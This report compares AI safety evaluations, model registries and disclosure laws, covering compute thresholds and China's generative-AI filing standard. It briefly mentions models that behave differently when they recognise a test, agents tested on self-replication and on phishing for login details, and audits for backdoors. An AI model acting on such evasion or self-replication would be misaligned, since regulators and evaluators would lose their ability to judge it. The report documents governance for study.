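# AI safety evaluations, model registries and disclosure rules: how they compare and what they tell regulators

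## The three instruments and the questions used to compare them

AI safety evaluations, model registries and disclosure requirements are three instruments governments use to learn about AI systems. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, done to find out whether the model could cause serious harm. A model registry is a government database in which developers must enter their models or algorithms. A disclosure requirement is a duty to give specified information about an AI system to the public, users or an authority. China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each use at least one of the three, in forms ranging from binding law to company promises.

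Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and all three instruments address this gap. A company that trains a large model has records of the training run, its own test results and logs of customer use, while officials have almost none of this. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe regulators as unable to observe a model's capabilities directly, so they act on public scores, audits, incident reports and news coverage. In September 2024, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues wrote in *AI Model Registries* that governments had to rely on whatever developers chose to share. Several laws have since made some reporting compulsory, but the gap remains, and it is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to determine which internal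 systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments should be able to restrain AI development, describes a worst case in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows of it.

### Who learns what from each instrument

Most evaluations are benchmarks or red-teaming exercises. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find ways to misuse it. The result goes first to whoever ran the test. If the developer ran it, a regulator learns the outcome only when the company shares it. If a government safety institute ran it, the state gets the result directly, though the public may hear little.

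A registry entry goes to the regulator, and registries differ in whether anyone else can read it. The research group Convergence Analysis covered registries in one instalment of its 2024 review of AI regulation and evaluations in another, *AI Safety Evaluations*. The group found that registries usually ask for basic facts such as a model's purpose, computational size and algorithmic features, and sometimes for benchmark results or a description of hazards. These government registries hold descriptions of models, and the government decides what developers must enter. Software engineers also use "model registry" to mean a company's private store of trained models, where developers track versions and compare training runs. The company decides what goes into that store and who can see it.

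Disclosure has the widest range of recipients. The public can read a model card or system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits and test results. An authority may receive incident reports or confidential documents, such as the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use that California requires. Users see a label on a generated picture or a notice that they are talking to a machine, but regulators learn nothing about the underlying model from either.

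The instruments overlap. A registry form can demand evaluation results, and a disclosure law can make a company publish them.

### FLOP and compute thresholds

Rules aimed at the most capable models usually identify them by the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, which counts the total operations in a training run, from FLOPS, which measures how many operations a chip or cluster performs per second. A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher.

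McKernon and colleagues thought that good tests of capability would be the ideal criterion, but they judged the tests of 2024 inadequate. They instead used proxies: compute, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data. One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training ends.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for doing so:

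C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose an invented company, Marlow, trains a model, Heron, on 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, and the chips average half of their peak.

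20,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Heron's training compute is more than eight times the European threshold and just below the American one. For comparison, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists developers' figures of 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and the research group Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5.

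Marlow supplies every number in the Heron calculation, and the least certain is the utilisation rate, U. At 60 percent utilisation, the total would be about 1.03 × 10^26, and Heron would cross the American threshold too. *Thomson* (2026), a real developer's account of training its own models, found that measured utilisation gave a total about 2.2 times as high as a flat assumption of 30 percent. Those models were so far below 10^25 that the difference did not move them across that threshold. The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent, and a margin of that size around Heron's figure would extend past 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the existing regimes and found that none had an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report.

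A model's FLOP count also depends on which computation is included. The Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, but not testing or failed experiments. When a smaller model learns from a "parent" model, a technique known as distillation, the Commission also leaves out the parent's training. A small model can therefore learn a good deal from a large one without the large model's training being added to its FLOP count.

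Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. As of May 2026, Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A month earlier, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

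### Legal form and the six questions

The same duty can have very different force depending on its source. A law binds because a legislature passed it. A ministry, agency or other executive body can make rules using powers the law gives it, and these rules are usually quicker to change. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new act going through Parliament.

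A code of practice spells out how a company can meet a duty that the law states only in broad terms. Signing is voluntary, but the duty applies either way. A signatory that keeps to the EU's code can point to it as evidence of compliance, while a company that hasn't signed must show compliance by other means and may get more requests for information. People often call this advantage a presumption of compliance, but the Commission's guidelines reserve the term "presumption of conformity" for formal technical standards.

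A voluntary pledge is not legally binding, so a company that breaks one risks mainly its reputation. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024, are an example.

*Internal Deployment Gaps* describes ordinary oversight as a sequence in which the authority determines whether an activity falls within its jurisdiction, compels disclosure, assesses compliance and then enforces. An authority that fails at the start of the sequence has nothing to work on later. Six questions, in roughly the same order, make very different regimes comparable:

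1. **What is its legal form?** It may be a law, a rule under a law, a code of practice or a pledge.
2. **Whom does it cover?** California combines 10^26 FLOP with annual revenue of at least $500 million. China registers algorithms by their power to sway or mobilise the public, whatever their size.
3. **What must the developer hand over?** The answer can be as little as a contact address or as much as full test results.
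4. **Who receives it?** A regulator, the public and the users of a product can each do different things with the same fact.
5. **Who checks it?** In the United States, laboratories that handle certain dangerous substances must register, and inspectors confirm what they disclose. An entry that nobody checks is still only the registrant's statement.
6. **What happens on failure?** McKernon and colleagues note that developers have reasons to stay off a registry, among them the time it takes and the prospect of further regulation. They propose fines as a share of turnover, plus a duty on business customers to use only registered models, so that an unregistered developer also loses sales.

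### One model through all three instruments

Suppose that Marlow wants to sell Heron in a country that has a registry, a safety institute and a disclosure law.

Marlow first files a registry entry with the fields that McKernon and colleagues recommend. These cover the company's details; the number of parameters; the compute; the amount, type and source of the training data; an outline of the model's architecture and security; the results of Marlow's own tests; and its plans for monitoring after release. From the entry, an official learns that Heron exists, whom to contact about it and which other rules probably apply, which is more than the news would provide. But the compute total, the description of the data and the test scores are Marlow's own claims, and the registry doesn't include any model that Marlow chose not to file.

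Next, the safety institute tests Heron before release. Suppose its testers find that Heron cannot complete a simulated break-in to a company network but will write malicious code if the user disguises the request. The official now has findings that do not rely on Marlow's account of its own tests, though they still depend on the access Marlow gave. Only Marlow can vouch that the version it put on sale is the one the institute tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if its access or resources were limited. It adds that models are increasingly likely to recognise tests and to behave differently in them than in ordinary use.

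The next instrument is disclosure. Marlow publishes a system card and a safety framework, which describes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. It must also report serious incidents. The official can now compare Marlow's conduct with its published commitments, and outside researchers can try to reproduce the scores on the card. An incident report may reveal a danger that every test missed. Marlow still initially decides which results go on the card and which events count as incidents.

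With all three files, the official would know a good deal about Heron. But she could not tell whether Marlow had a stronger model that it used only for its own research, unless a rule covered internal use and Marlow obeyed it. She also could not check Marlow's judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

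### The comparison with drug registration

Reviewers often compare these instruments with the registration of medicines. Convergence Analysis says drug regulators typically require basic information such as ingredients, dosage and adverse effects; clinical trials before sale that demonstrate safety and efficacy; and surveillance afterwards, with incident reports, investigations and recalls. It expected much of this structure to transfer directly to AI models. The idea still has prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who wants an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

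The basic information and the later surveillance carry over fairly well to AI, but the trial between them does not, because AI has no test with the standing of a clinical trial. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once many of them score near the top, and test conditions differ from real use. Red-team results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use, and researchers have questioned whether the method gives reproducible results. A general-purpose model also has no single use to test against, whereas a drug enters its trial with a stated use.

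McKernon and colleagues, writing for the same research group as the 2024 review, argue that licences and mandatory standards suit mature industries, where people understand the risks and remedies. They therefore think a registry should, for now, only gather information, not grant or refuse permission. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which urges serious consideration of an approval regime for frontier models, recommends that regulators lay the groundwork first.

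The analogy also fails because a model, unlike a drug, changes after it is released. Its developer updates it, and other companies retrain it on their own data. Under the EU's test for retraining, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it in *EU AI Act unpacked*, a company that modifies a model counts as a provider in its own right if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron that would take about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. Companies can alter a model a great deal with less compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute thresholds it compared covered inference, the computing that a model does while in use, and concluded that such thresholds serve as a first screen and do not govern what happens after training.

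Chemicals may offer a closer parallel than drugs. Under the EU's REACH regulation, which McKernon and colleagues also describe, a supplier that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it and provide safety data. Public authorities evaluate the submissions, and only substances of high concern need special authorisation. Compute thresholds for models already work roughly like the tonnage threshold for chemicals. Evaluating submissions is harder to copy, because the authorities would need their own tests and reason to trust them.

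## How the comparative reviews were done and what they found

The first comparative reviews were based mainly on reading laws. In March 2024 Convergence Analysis published separate articles on evaluations, registries and disclosure, and it later gathered these and others into a report on AI regulation as of May 2024. Convergence Analysis (2024) chose the United States, the EU and China because nearly all the leading AI companies and their infrastructure fall under one of the three. Each article introduces a topic, goes through the rules in each place and ends with the group's own analysis, which often includes a forecast. Most of that analysis can now be checked against later events.

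### The 2024 reviews, checked against December 2026

The boldest claim was in the evaluations article, where Convergence Analysis argued that the tools needed to evaluate the safety of advanced models did not yet exist. Lawmakers who wanted to require developers to pass a safety test therefore had no reliable test to name.

The group's main example was a pilot by METR, a non-profit that designs safety tests. METR's researchers built four agents, each a language model connected to software that let it run code and use a browser. They gave the agents twelve tasks that tested whether they could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. All four agents found a password stored in a file system. None managed to trick a university student into giving up login details, and one based its emails on research about a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that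 the agents were far from able to survive and spread on their own, but acknowledged that the tests were not robust and that better agents might soon do much better. It would be hard for a legislature to make a licence depend on a test with these weaknesses.

By December 2026, the EU and Korea had both legislated on AI evaluations without waiting for a settled test. The EU's AI Act obliges companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to test them adversarially, and Korea's Framework Act also places an evaluation duty on developers. The lack of good tests shows in the content of the rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that the great majority of evaluation rules name a type of test but give no threshold, benchmark or definition of failure.

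The group's account of who does the testing is now partly out of date. In 2024 the group could name arguably one reputable independent organisation, METR, that audited frontier models for dangers other than misalignment. Schwab and colleagues describe a small industry that now includes METR and Apollo Research, which test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. METR also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. But evaluators report inconsistent access to models, and they get days rather than weeks to do the work.

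Convergence Analysis also predicted that legislators would not be content to let companies assess themselves. So far they mostly have been, at least in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation in those jurisdictions, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. Convergence Analysis thought more independent testing was needed within five years, a period that runs until 2029.

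Convergence Analysis found that every leading government had adopted some form of registry, each with a different aim. It thought China's registry served mainly to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. It expected the EU's planned database of systems used in sensitive areas, such as health care and education, to work mostly as a contact directory. The United States wanted to keep track of the most powerful models and protect them from theft without slowing the industry down.

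The description of China and the EU is still accurate, although the EU has postponed the duties that would fill its database. The group expected registration in the United States to begin with the next generation of models, in 2024 or 2025, because no existing model had reached the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Models have since reached it, but the US government withdrew the requirement in 2025, so the claim that every leading government has a registry is no longer true, at least at the federal level. The group also expected governments to build later duties, such as incident reporting, on top of their registries, but California has since required incident reports without first setting up a model registry.

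The disclosure article dealt mostly with labels and watermarks on AI-generated content. Convergence Analysis judged that mandatory labels were cheap and easy to add but that a motivated user could remove them. For example, anyone can crop out the coloured squares that OpenAI's Dall-E 2 put in the corner of its pictures. Watermarks are harder to find. In the simplest kind, a program changes the last binary digit of some values in an image file, such as from 73 to 72. Viewers don't notice, but software that checks those digits can read the message. Ordinary editing can destroy a mark this faint. Sturdier watermarks alter the picture more, which makes them easier to detect, and text has much less room for hidden marks.

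This still holds as a technical point, but the article did not discuss requirements for developers to publish safety frameworks, which "disclosure" has since come to include. California enacted such requirements in September 2025.

The group ran into the limits of reading laws. It worked partly from a draft of the EU's AI Act and reported that powerful general-purpose models would have to pass a "conformity assessment", a formal check before sale. Those models are now subject to the testing duty described above instead. Chinese rules require developers to file a security self-assessment with the algorithm registry, but the filings are not public, so the group could report the duty but not what the assessment had to contain or how officials defined security.

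### Coding the rules of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined what individual rules require, of whom and with what legal force. They covered the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. They call these "AI middle powers", meaning places that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers. The study therefore excludes the United States and China, as well as every law that governs a frontier developer in its home country.

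The work ran from 8 June to 30 July 2026. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same terms for every jurisdiction. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that contained rules aimed at its particular risks. The search produced 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. The team left out voluntary pledges by companies and anything related to defence or national security.

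The researchers extracted provisions from these documents in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting uses or capabilities and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. A provision was normally one section of a document. If a completed search found nothing in an area, the team recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody had checked. This gave 382 provisions and 205 absences. The AI model Claude proposed the coding for about four-fifths of these records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

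The EU's rule on serious incidents involving systemic-risk models shows how the coding works. The coder records that the model's provider must report a serious incident to the AI Office and can be fined for failing to do so. For the deadline, the coder copies the law's wording, "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues treat a reporting duty as complete only if it has a recipient, a trigger, a fixed period and a consequence, so the EU duty is incomplete because it has no fixed period. Of the 27 provisions they found that require or recommend incident reporting, only three state both a period and a consequence. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

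The finding most directly relevant to what regulators learn is that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessments require the assessor to share the result with a named authority. Schwab and colleagues write that 65 percent expressly do not require this, and the rest do not address it.

These percentages do not measure how often a company may keep its risk assessment to itself, because they combine duties on companies with duties on public authorities. About 46 percent of the risk-assessment duties fall on public authorities, and an agency that assesses a risk itself already has the result. The word "expressly" may also be too strong. Coders recorded whether the assessor must share the output as "Yes", "No" or "Not specified", and a text marked "No" may simply lack the requirement, without ruling anything out.

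The more secure finding is that little of this binds the companies that build models. Only the EU and Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require developers to assess such risks. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, six are binding law, and two of those apply to developers. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

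The two strictest regimes can also cover different models. Korea sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and adds two conditions, on whether the model is state of the art and how severe its risks are. Marlow's Heron would fall in the EU's class but not in Korea's.

Every reporting duty in the sample requires one company or public body to report on its own systems, and no authority has the job of combining the reports. Nobody would therefore be responsible for noticing the same failure in several companies' models, which is another gap that would not appear in a study of any single law.

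Interviews revealed the method's main weakness, which is that coding guidance as non-binding can understate its force in practice. Japan has no binding law in the dataset, which makes its regime look weak on paper. But a Japanese expert told the researchers that people who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey", and Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI gets its force from government contracts. Guidance from the United Arab Emirates' central bank also counts as non-binding, although a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Schwab and colleagues accept that their coding alone could not have revealed any of this. They interviewed experts on only Canada, Chile and Japan, and relied on written checks for the other seventeen jurisdictions.

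They acknowledge other limits too. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which partly explains the EU's strong showing. The number of provisions measures how dense the rules are, not how strong. They don't count a duty to report near misses, in which nobody was harmed, as incident reporting. The paper is still a working draft.

### Scoring 24 countries on public evidence

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from frontier AI. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the project. The 24 countries include the United States and China, and thirteen of them are also in the twenty-jurisdiction study.

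The assessors used 130 detailed indicators, which they grouped into 22 broader ones and then into six dimensions. They relied on public information up to 31 August 2026 and placed each country in a tier on each of the 22 broader indicators. Tiers S and A mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen countries reached that level for setting and updating standards. The figures for the instruments in this report are lower:

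| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure, transparency reports and records of safety commitments | 10 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Registration of AI systems, auditing of their activity and detection of anomalies | 6 |

Fewer than 40 percent of the countries reached this level for red-teaming and safety audits. Both this study and the twenty-jurisdiction one found that incident reporting was a weak point, but the two are not fully independent because they have thirteen countries in common.

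The assessors went somewhat further than coding laws. For incident reporting, they looked for a legal duty, an official channel, and evidence that officials had received and handled specific incidents. For registration, they looked for a filing system and for audits or inspections. A country with a good law can therefore do badly if nobody uses it.

The drawback is that a single grade covers several different things, so a country with a large registry and no audits could end up in the same tier as one with a few audits and no registry. The evidence also has to be public, so a regulator that receives useful reports in confidence and never mentions them looks the same as one that receives none.

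The source is also a reason for caution, because the writing group came from Chinese institutions and China is one of the countries assessed. The contributors, some of whom only commented, include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. These ties are a good reason to want someone else to repeat the scoring, though they don't show that the scores are biased. The World Internet Conference itself warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

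### What each kind of review can show

Researchers also score AI companies on their published safety documents in much the same way. Counting field checks and advice on implementation, there are five kinds of review.

| Kind of review | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading legal texts | What a rule demands, and of whom | Whether anyone complies |
| Counting provisions | Patterns and gaps across many countries | Whether anyone complies, and how much force guidance has in practice |
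| Scoring published documents | What governments or companies have made public | Confidential reports, and whether the published claims are true |
| Checking compliance in the field | How many organisations did what the rule requires | Whether officials needed or used the information |
| Advising on implementation | Where a rule is likely to fail, and how to repair it | Whether the prediction is right |

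Reading laws and counting their provisions cannot show whether a regulator learned anything, because these methods cover only the duty. Suppose a law requires Marlow to send the ministry its risk assessment of Heron. Marlow might never send it, or might send a copy of the system card it has already published. Or it might send an unpublished test in which Heron wrote malicious code, and an official might read it and call the company the same day. The ministry learns something only in the last case. But the law is the same in all three, so a reviewer will describe it the same way each time, and a coder will fill in the same boxes.

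A count of binding duties can also understate how much a regulator learns. The interviewee said that guidance in Japan works like an order, so a ministry there may learn a great deal through guidance that the count leaves out.

To settle the matter, a reviewer would need to know what the regulator received, whether it already had that information and what it did next. Schwab and colleagues list this as future work and say it requires fieldwork, not document review.

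Field checks provide part of the evidence. The disclosure article by Convergence Analysis cites a 2020 survey of the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom. Of the sites the researchers could examine automatically, only 11.8 percent complied with the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. Reading the law could not have revealed that rate. But the survey measured what websites did, and the data-protection regulator may have known no more afterwards than before.

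Schwab and colleagues report a more encouraging example from Chile. The national consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI, and industry resisted at first. According to an expert the researchers interviewed, chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. This is one person's observation, but it concerns behaviour that a survey could check.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the American Enterprise Institute, two Washington think tanks, have published advisory reviews of the new US state laws. Forward-looking reviews like these can identify problems such as a missing deadline or an understaffed office before they do any damage, but they cannot serve as evidence that a law works.

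The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it was too early to assess the effects of these governance measures in detail. This was reasonable because, when the report came out in early 2026, the EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied only since August 2025 and Korea's law had been in force for only a few weeks.

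## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filing

China announced the first registry of algorithms in 2021, and Convergence Analysis still considered it the most comprehensive in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, opened it on 1 March 2022 as a website where companies file their algorithms and anyone can look up the entries, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). The CAC has since added a stricter procedure for chatbots and other generative AI services. Companies complete the two procedures at different times and submit different information for each, although Convergence Analysis described them as a single registry.

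### The rules of 2021, 2022 and 2023

In December 2021 the CAC and three other agencies issued provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) gives in English. The provisions are agency rules, not legislation. They cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results or allocate work, so they apply to both video feeds and software that assigns jobs to couriers.

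Providers must file these algorithms with the registry only if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning the services can shape what people think or move them to act together. The provisions define neither phrase.

A provider must file within ten working days of starting the service. It reports its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm and what it intends to publish, and attaches its own assessment of the algorithm. The authorities then have 30 working days to respond, so a service could run for eight weeks before it receives a filing number. If the papers are complete, the authorities issue the number and publish the entry. The provisions mention incomplete papers as the only ground for refusal, so the procedure works as a notification rather than a licence.

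The provisions also require these providers to carry out a security assessment. The authorities can run their own assessments, set deadlines for correcting problems and demand technical help and data from the company. They first warn a company that doesn't file. If it refuses to comply, or the case is serious, they can suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,400 to US$14,000), which is a small sum for a large technology company. A company that files false information faces the same fine and loses its filing.

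The 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, extended the filing duty with the same trigger and added companies that supply such technology to other businesses. ChinaZ's *网信办发布第四批深度合成服务算法备案信息 小米大语言模型算法等在列*, a news report on the fourth batch of these filings, reproduces the published entries, which list the name of the algorithm, the company and its role, the product, the purpose and the filing number. The phone maker Vivo, for example, filed the language model behind two of its apps. According to its entry, the model takes typed instructions and can write, summarise, translate and produce code. The entry doesn't include the model's size, training data or test results.

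The same batch includes an algorithm that removes handwriting and watermarks from scanned pages and another that shows shoppers how a garment would look on a model. Neither seems likely to mobilise anyone, so either officials interpret the filing trigger broadly or companies file to be safe. The entries don't show which explanation is right.

The CAC and six other regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023, three months after a public draft (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The measures took effect that August. Article 2 applies them to services that generate content for the public in mainland China and excludes research and internal business use (English text in AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). Article 17 requires a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing,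 again only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

The CAC turned this assessment into a separate filing for generative AI services. China's Ministry of Public Security describes that filing as an entry procedure, according to *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, a December 2026 report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. A company therefore completes it before opening the service to the public, while the algorithm filing can follow the launch. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model follows a lighter procedure, registering the product with the local cyberspace office.

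### Filing a chatbot step by step

Suppose Marlow, the invented company from the earlier example, wants to offer Heron as a chatbot to the public in mainland China. The reference for its security assessment is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it in full. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape opinion. Its drafters included government bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

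The standard replaced a technical document that the same committee, TC260, issued on 29 February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) noted that the earlier document added an assessment of the supply chain behind a model's hardware and software. The 2025 standard covers personal information and copyrighted works in training data in more detail than its draft did, but CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

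Marlow starts with its training data. Before it collects anything from a website, a supplier or an open dataset, it samples the source and rejects it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection, with the same limit. It then filters all the data and checks samples of each type, such as text or images. It must combine any foreign data with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard doesn't quantify.

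Marlow also needs a good deal of paperwork. The assessment methods in the standard include a review of these records:

- checks on each data source, with licences, contracts and users' consent
- the rules for data annotation (the labelling of examples used in training), and proof that Marlow trained and tested the annotators
- the technical description of the model and its training records
- security audits, including searches for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour
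- the user agreement and the handling of complaints.

Next, Marlow builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The risks fall under five headings: content that violates "socialist core values" (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial violations such as copyright infringement (five), violations of other people's rights (seven), and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice (two). Each risk under the first two headings needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so Marlow can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. Marlow must update the bank every month.

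Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test Heron's refusals, one with questions it should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. Marlow also compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, to screen data and answers.

The standard sets these samples and pass marks:

| What Marlow tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96 percent acceptable |
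| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type | 98 percent acceptable |
| Heron's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Heron's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions Heron should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions Heron should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

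Heron can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that declined every question about politics would fail.

The weakness of this procedure is that Marlow can write the questions, choose the sample and mark the answers itself, so a pass partly reflects how hard Marlow made the questions. The standard is also a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so an official could repeat the tests with other questions.

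Marlow then applies through its local cyberspace office. Beijing's office has a telephone line for enquiries and applications, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The national CAC completes the filing. Once Heron is online, its website or app must prominently show the model's name and filing number, and separate rules require labels on its output. The standard also calls for another in-house assessment after each important update.

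### What the public can see

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, and local offices had registered 955 applications or features that use filed models. These are the latest official totals, published on 20 November in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so local registrations more than doubled in ten months. Beijing accounted for 325 filed services by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total.

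ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the totals are not a count of Chinese models or AI companies. The totals also include only successful applications. Without the number of refusals and withdrawals, an outsider can't tell whether the review is a real obstacle or a formality.

The filing appears to matter commercially. Apple completed the filing for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, on 8 July 2026, and the Hong Kong news service etnet took this as a sign that the features would reach Chinese iPhones sooner. Etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) reports that filing numbers for Apple's service and two Alibaba models appeared in the telecoms ministry's records for several iPhones in September. Anyone can use the numbers to see which AI services a phone carries.

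The evidence behind a filing number stays with the authorities. The 2024 review found that the algorithm registry does not publish companies' self-assessments. The 2021 provisions also require officials to keep confidential the trade secrets and personal information they learn during assessments. An outsider can therefore learn that a service exists, who runs it and what it is for, but not how many bad answers it gave in testing or what kind they were.

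The public notices also contain little information about changes to models. The notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new filings but only one change to an existing filing, although more than 1,100 services were already on the CAC's list. Chinese developers release new versions much more often than that, so either most updates don't count as changes to the filed information or companies aren't reporting them. In both cases, a service's entry may describe an older model than the one people are using.

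### What the police found after filing

During 2026 police across China inspected AI models and services that had filed or registered. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published the results on 6 December, and Lianhe Zaobao reported them. More than 60 percent of the companies inspected had problems with the source, annotation or use of their training data. More than 200 AI services had not met separate cybersecurity classification requirements, which involve grading a system and testing its defences.

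The inspections found that leading model developers had left the vetting and training of outsourced annotators entirely to contractors, and did not know or supervise what the contractors did. The national standard expects providers to keep training and test records for annotators. Some developers may have filed before the standard took effect, and others may have submitted documents that didn't match their practice. The inspections don't establish which happened, but they show that a filing number is weak evidence of how a company handles its data. The bureau warned that filing is not proof of safety.

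Many companies also believed that the developer's filing covered any product built on its model. The bureau answered that a company offering such a product to the public is itself a provider and must register and assess the product. So the 955 registrations probably understate the number of products that should be registered.

The newspaper's account doesn't give the number of companies inspected or explain how the police chose them. If the police picked companies they already suspected, the 60 percent figure would overstate the problem among filed services generally. Even so, these inspections are the closest thing to a field check of the Chinese system, and they found failures that the filing procedure had not eliminated.

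### Political control or early information

Convergence Analysis interprets the registry as mainly a political tool. Zou's *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* likewise describes the 2023 measures as aimed particularly at the safety of information content.

The standard supports much of this. The first risk on its list is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and the second includes harming the national image. The eight risks under "socialist core values" receive at least 1,600 of the 2,500 keywords that the standard reserves for particular risks, although the keywords must cover 17 risks in all. Chatbots must also answer questions about China's system and history, which gives the state some influence over what they say as well as what they leave out.

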